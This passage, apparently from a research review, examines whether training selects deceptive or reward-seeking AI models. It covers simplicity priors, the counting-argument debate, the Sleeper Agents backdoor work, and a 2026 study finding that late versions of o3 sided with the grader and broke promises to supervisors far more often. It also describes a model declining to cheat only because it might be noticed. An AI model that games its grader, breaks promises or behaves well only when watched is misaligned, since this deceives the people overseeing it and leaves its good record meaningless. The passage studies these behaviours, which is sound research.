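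A bound that still holds when the data changes gives only limited protection against a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, because it limits only the total error. A bound of 11,000 bits allows 550 errors of 20 bits each, and all of them could come after the change. The bound also assumes that the predictor keeps updating. Developers usually stop changing a network's weights when they put it to use, and a network with frozen weights can repeat the same error forever.

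Bushnaq also makes two conjectures about how similar the two kinds of induction are. The first is that induction over programs can do about as well as any network, given enough time and memory, because programs can simulate networks. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true. The second is that a network's prior can do about as well as any program within the limits. This is probably false in general, because the definition of a network here is loose enough to include polynomials.

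The second conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write out their reasoning. Bushnaq tried to prove this but failed, because it is hard to leave unused parameters completely unconstrained. If a short program leaves a neuron unused, we can give that neuron a very negative bias so that it never fires, and its other weights then hardly matter. But the bias has to stay negative. If that rules out half its range, the description grows by one bit for every unused neuron.

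### How far gradient descent is from Bayesian learning

Real training starts from one setting of a network's weights and adjusts them in small steps, rather than averaging over all networks. It can therefore find only solutions reachable through a series of improvements.

In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Bushnaq debates this with Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob. Bushnaq had suggested in a talk that fitting a large function to data by local search is a low-compute approximation of Solomonoff induction, because simple functions take up exponentially more of parameter space. Vaintrob objected that what gradient descent can find matters even more than the prior, because at each point training moves the network to the most efficient solution that is a small change from its current one. He thinks the solution that the Bayesian prior favors isn't learnable in any interesting real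 case.

Their example is parity. The input has 100 bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. Specifying the subset takes only 100 bits, and linear algebra can find it from slightly more than 100 examples. But on random inputs, a guess that is wrong about a single bit of the subset predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so gradient descent gets almost no signal that it is close. Vaintrob adds that a network that already has concepts of language and logic could find a solution another way, though probably not the one the prior favors.

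Bushnaq agreed, and called the talk an oversimplified first approximation. Training may be unable to reach a malign solution even if that solution takes up a lot of parameter space. But it may also be unable to reach the honest predictor in the error bound, and then the bound doesn't constrain the network that training produces.

There is some evidence that the Bayesian theory describes the order in which solutions appear. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The theory predicts that training goes from simple policies that perform poorly to complex ones that perform well. This happened in a small gridworld, where performance improved in sudden steps and a measure of the policy's complexity rose at the same time. One gridworld is a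 narrow test, and agreement on the order of the stages doesn't establish that training ends at the solution a Bayesian learner would favor.

### Whether these priors apply to trained networks at all

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject a larger part of the theory. Their 2024 essay criticizes counting arguments, which hold that training will probably produce a deceptive model because far more possible models are deceptive than honest. In the debate that followed, Belrose argued that deep learning searches over the parameters of a circuit with fixed structure, size and runtime, not over programs or circuits of varying lengths. A speed prior or a penalty on circuit size can't favor one candidate over another if they all have the same size and runtime. Belrose was willing to agree that the Solomonoff prior is malign, but took this as a reason not to model machine learning with it.

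Hubinger replied that restricting the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size is trivially easy and is how Hubinger usually does the analysis. Belrose asked for an example. One example is cut-off induction, which Bushnaq defined later. Every program has the same length, but programs that do something simple still get more weight because they leave more bits unread. The same reasoning applies to parameters, at least for Bayesian learning.

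Fixing the size restores the preference for short descriptions but doesn't create one for speed, because a program that finishes in ten steps has no more padded versions than one of equal length that takes all $T$ steps. It therefore doesn't support arguments that deception is too slow. A preference for small circuits might return indirectly, since a computation that uses more of a network leaves fewer parameters free to vary. How strong this effect is in real networks is unknown, and it concerns only the volume of parameter space a solution occupies, while training also depends on which solutions it can reach.

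The two sides also disagreed about what formal models are for. Hubinger compared them to a proof checker, which can detect mistakes in reasoning but not false assumptions. Belrose thought an obviously wrong formalism was worse than none, and preferred research on how networks actually generalize, including their well-documented tendency to learn smooth functions first. Another participant complained that the symbols made intuitions seem better supported than they were.

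Hubinger was by then more hopeful about experiments than about theory, and pointed to the Sleeper Agents work, in which Hubinger's team trained models to behave badly when given a trigger and to reason deceptively about it. Later safety training removed this reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger first said this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, then called it strong evidence against the idea instead. A critic considered it very weak evidence, because the team had trained the behavior in directly. Deception that a model develops by itself, as a means to some other goal, might be easier or harder to remove.

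A separate argument is that there is no particular reason to expect training to select inner search if search isn't the most efficient way to do the tasks that networks face. Gradient descent holds a network's time and memory fixed and tends to favor small weights instead of small circuits. This argument is about what happens by default, whereas Hubinger asked in his essay on minimal circuits whether deception could be ruled out in the worst case. The two are compatible, and it may be possible to repeat his construction with small weights in place of few gates. Researchers found planning in the Sokoban agent, so training selects search at least sometimes.

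### What training selected in o3

The strongest evidence about what large-scale training selects comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. It examined whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or to work out what the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) would reward.

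These are hard to tell apart because both lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training two copies of each version on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. They used training rather than a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test.

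Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It also grew, but less, for matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Little changed when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version that others had trained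 to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift toward the grader's preferences was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

It isn't clear how general this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. But Alexander Meinke, who co-authored the o3 study, thinks that models now become reward-seeking fairly consistently.

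For the theory, the o3 result supports one step of the argument about deceptive models, that a model can work out what training rewards each time it runs instead of storing it. The late version of o3 behaves as if it does something like this. Its architecture has a fixed size, but that didn't stop training from moving in this direction. (It also writes out its reasoning, so the number of layers isn't the limit on how long it can think.)

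The researchers deliberately defined reward-seeking to cover both a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake and one that pursues it as a means to something else, so the experiment isn't evidence that o3 is a deceptive model. It also doesn't show whether reward-seeking spread because it has a short description, takes up a lot of parameter space, or just scored well.

The result does bear on Gillen's objection to the error bound. A model that correctly anticipates its grader gets full reward, so training has nothing to correct. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat by writing the expected test results into its code, but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. Its spotless record is little evidence of what it would do if it thought nobody was checking. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to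 add training examples where the two goals lead to different behavior. That works for the green arrow in the maze, but it may not work here, because a reward-seeker is looking for whatever the new examples reward.

### Why varied training may favor general strategies

Meinke had earlier built a mathematical model, described in *Physics of RL* (2026), of how reward-seeking could spread. On each attempt at a task, the simulated learner either reasons about what will be rewarded or relies on habits specific to that task. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and the learner gets better at the approach it uses more. Improvements in one environment also carry over to similar ones.

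In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the habits improve too slowly to catch up, or if reward-seeking skill improves especially fast. Adding environments helps reward-seeking if it is more successful on average and carries over at least as well as the habits. Meinke found that if reward-seeking starts out rarer by some constant factor, it can still take over if the number of environments rises by another constant factor.

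In the basic version of the model, training continues until it has no further effect. Limiting the amount of training gives general strategies another advantage. In a simplified example, a developer can run at most a million training episodes. A good habit takes 20,000 episodes to learn in each environment, and a general strategy takes 500,000 but works everywhere. With ten environments, the habits take 200,000 episodes altogether, fewer than the general strategy. With 1,000 environments, they would take 20 million, and only the general strategy could be learned within the limit. This is Hubinger and colleagues' old argument that diverse environments favor inner search, measured in episodes instead of bits of optimization.

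In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including Meinke, presented a way to measure what drives such changes in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it against real training runs. Such measurements could test qualitative arguments like the one about varied training. That argument applies to any strategy that helps in many environments, not just reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* notes that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably generalizes well too.

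The training budget in the simplified example limits the outer search, not the model it selects. When the budget is too small to train a separate habit for every situation, training favors models that work things out as they run. A limit on the model's own runtime has the opposite effect.

Penalizing the model's runtime could counteract this, but Meinke's model explicitly leaves out such penalties, including those on the length of written reasoning. The same commenter wanted the model to include some kind of penalty, because a learner might never acquire reward-seeking if it were penalized for that on top of the skills it needs anyway. But the penalty would have to be large. Suppose thinking about the grader adds 200 tokens to each answer and raises the success rate by one percentage point, with a reward of 1 for success. A penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens would subtract only 0.002, a fifth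 of the gain. To outweigh the gain, the penalty would have to exceed 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and a correct answer that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning about the task itself would then lose more than half its reward.
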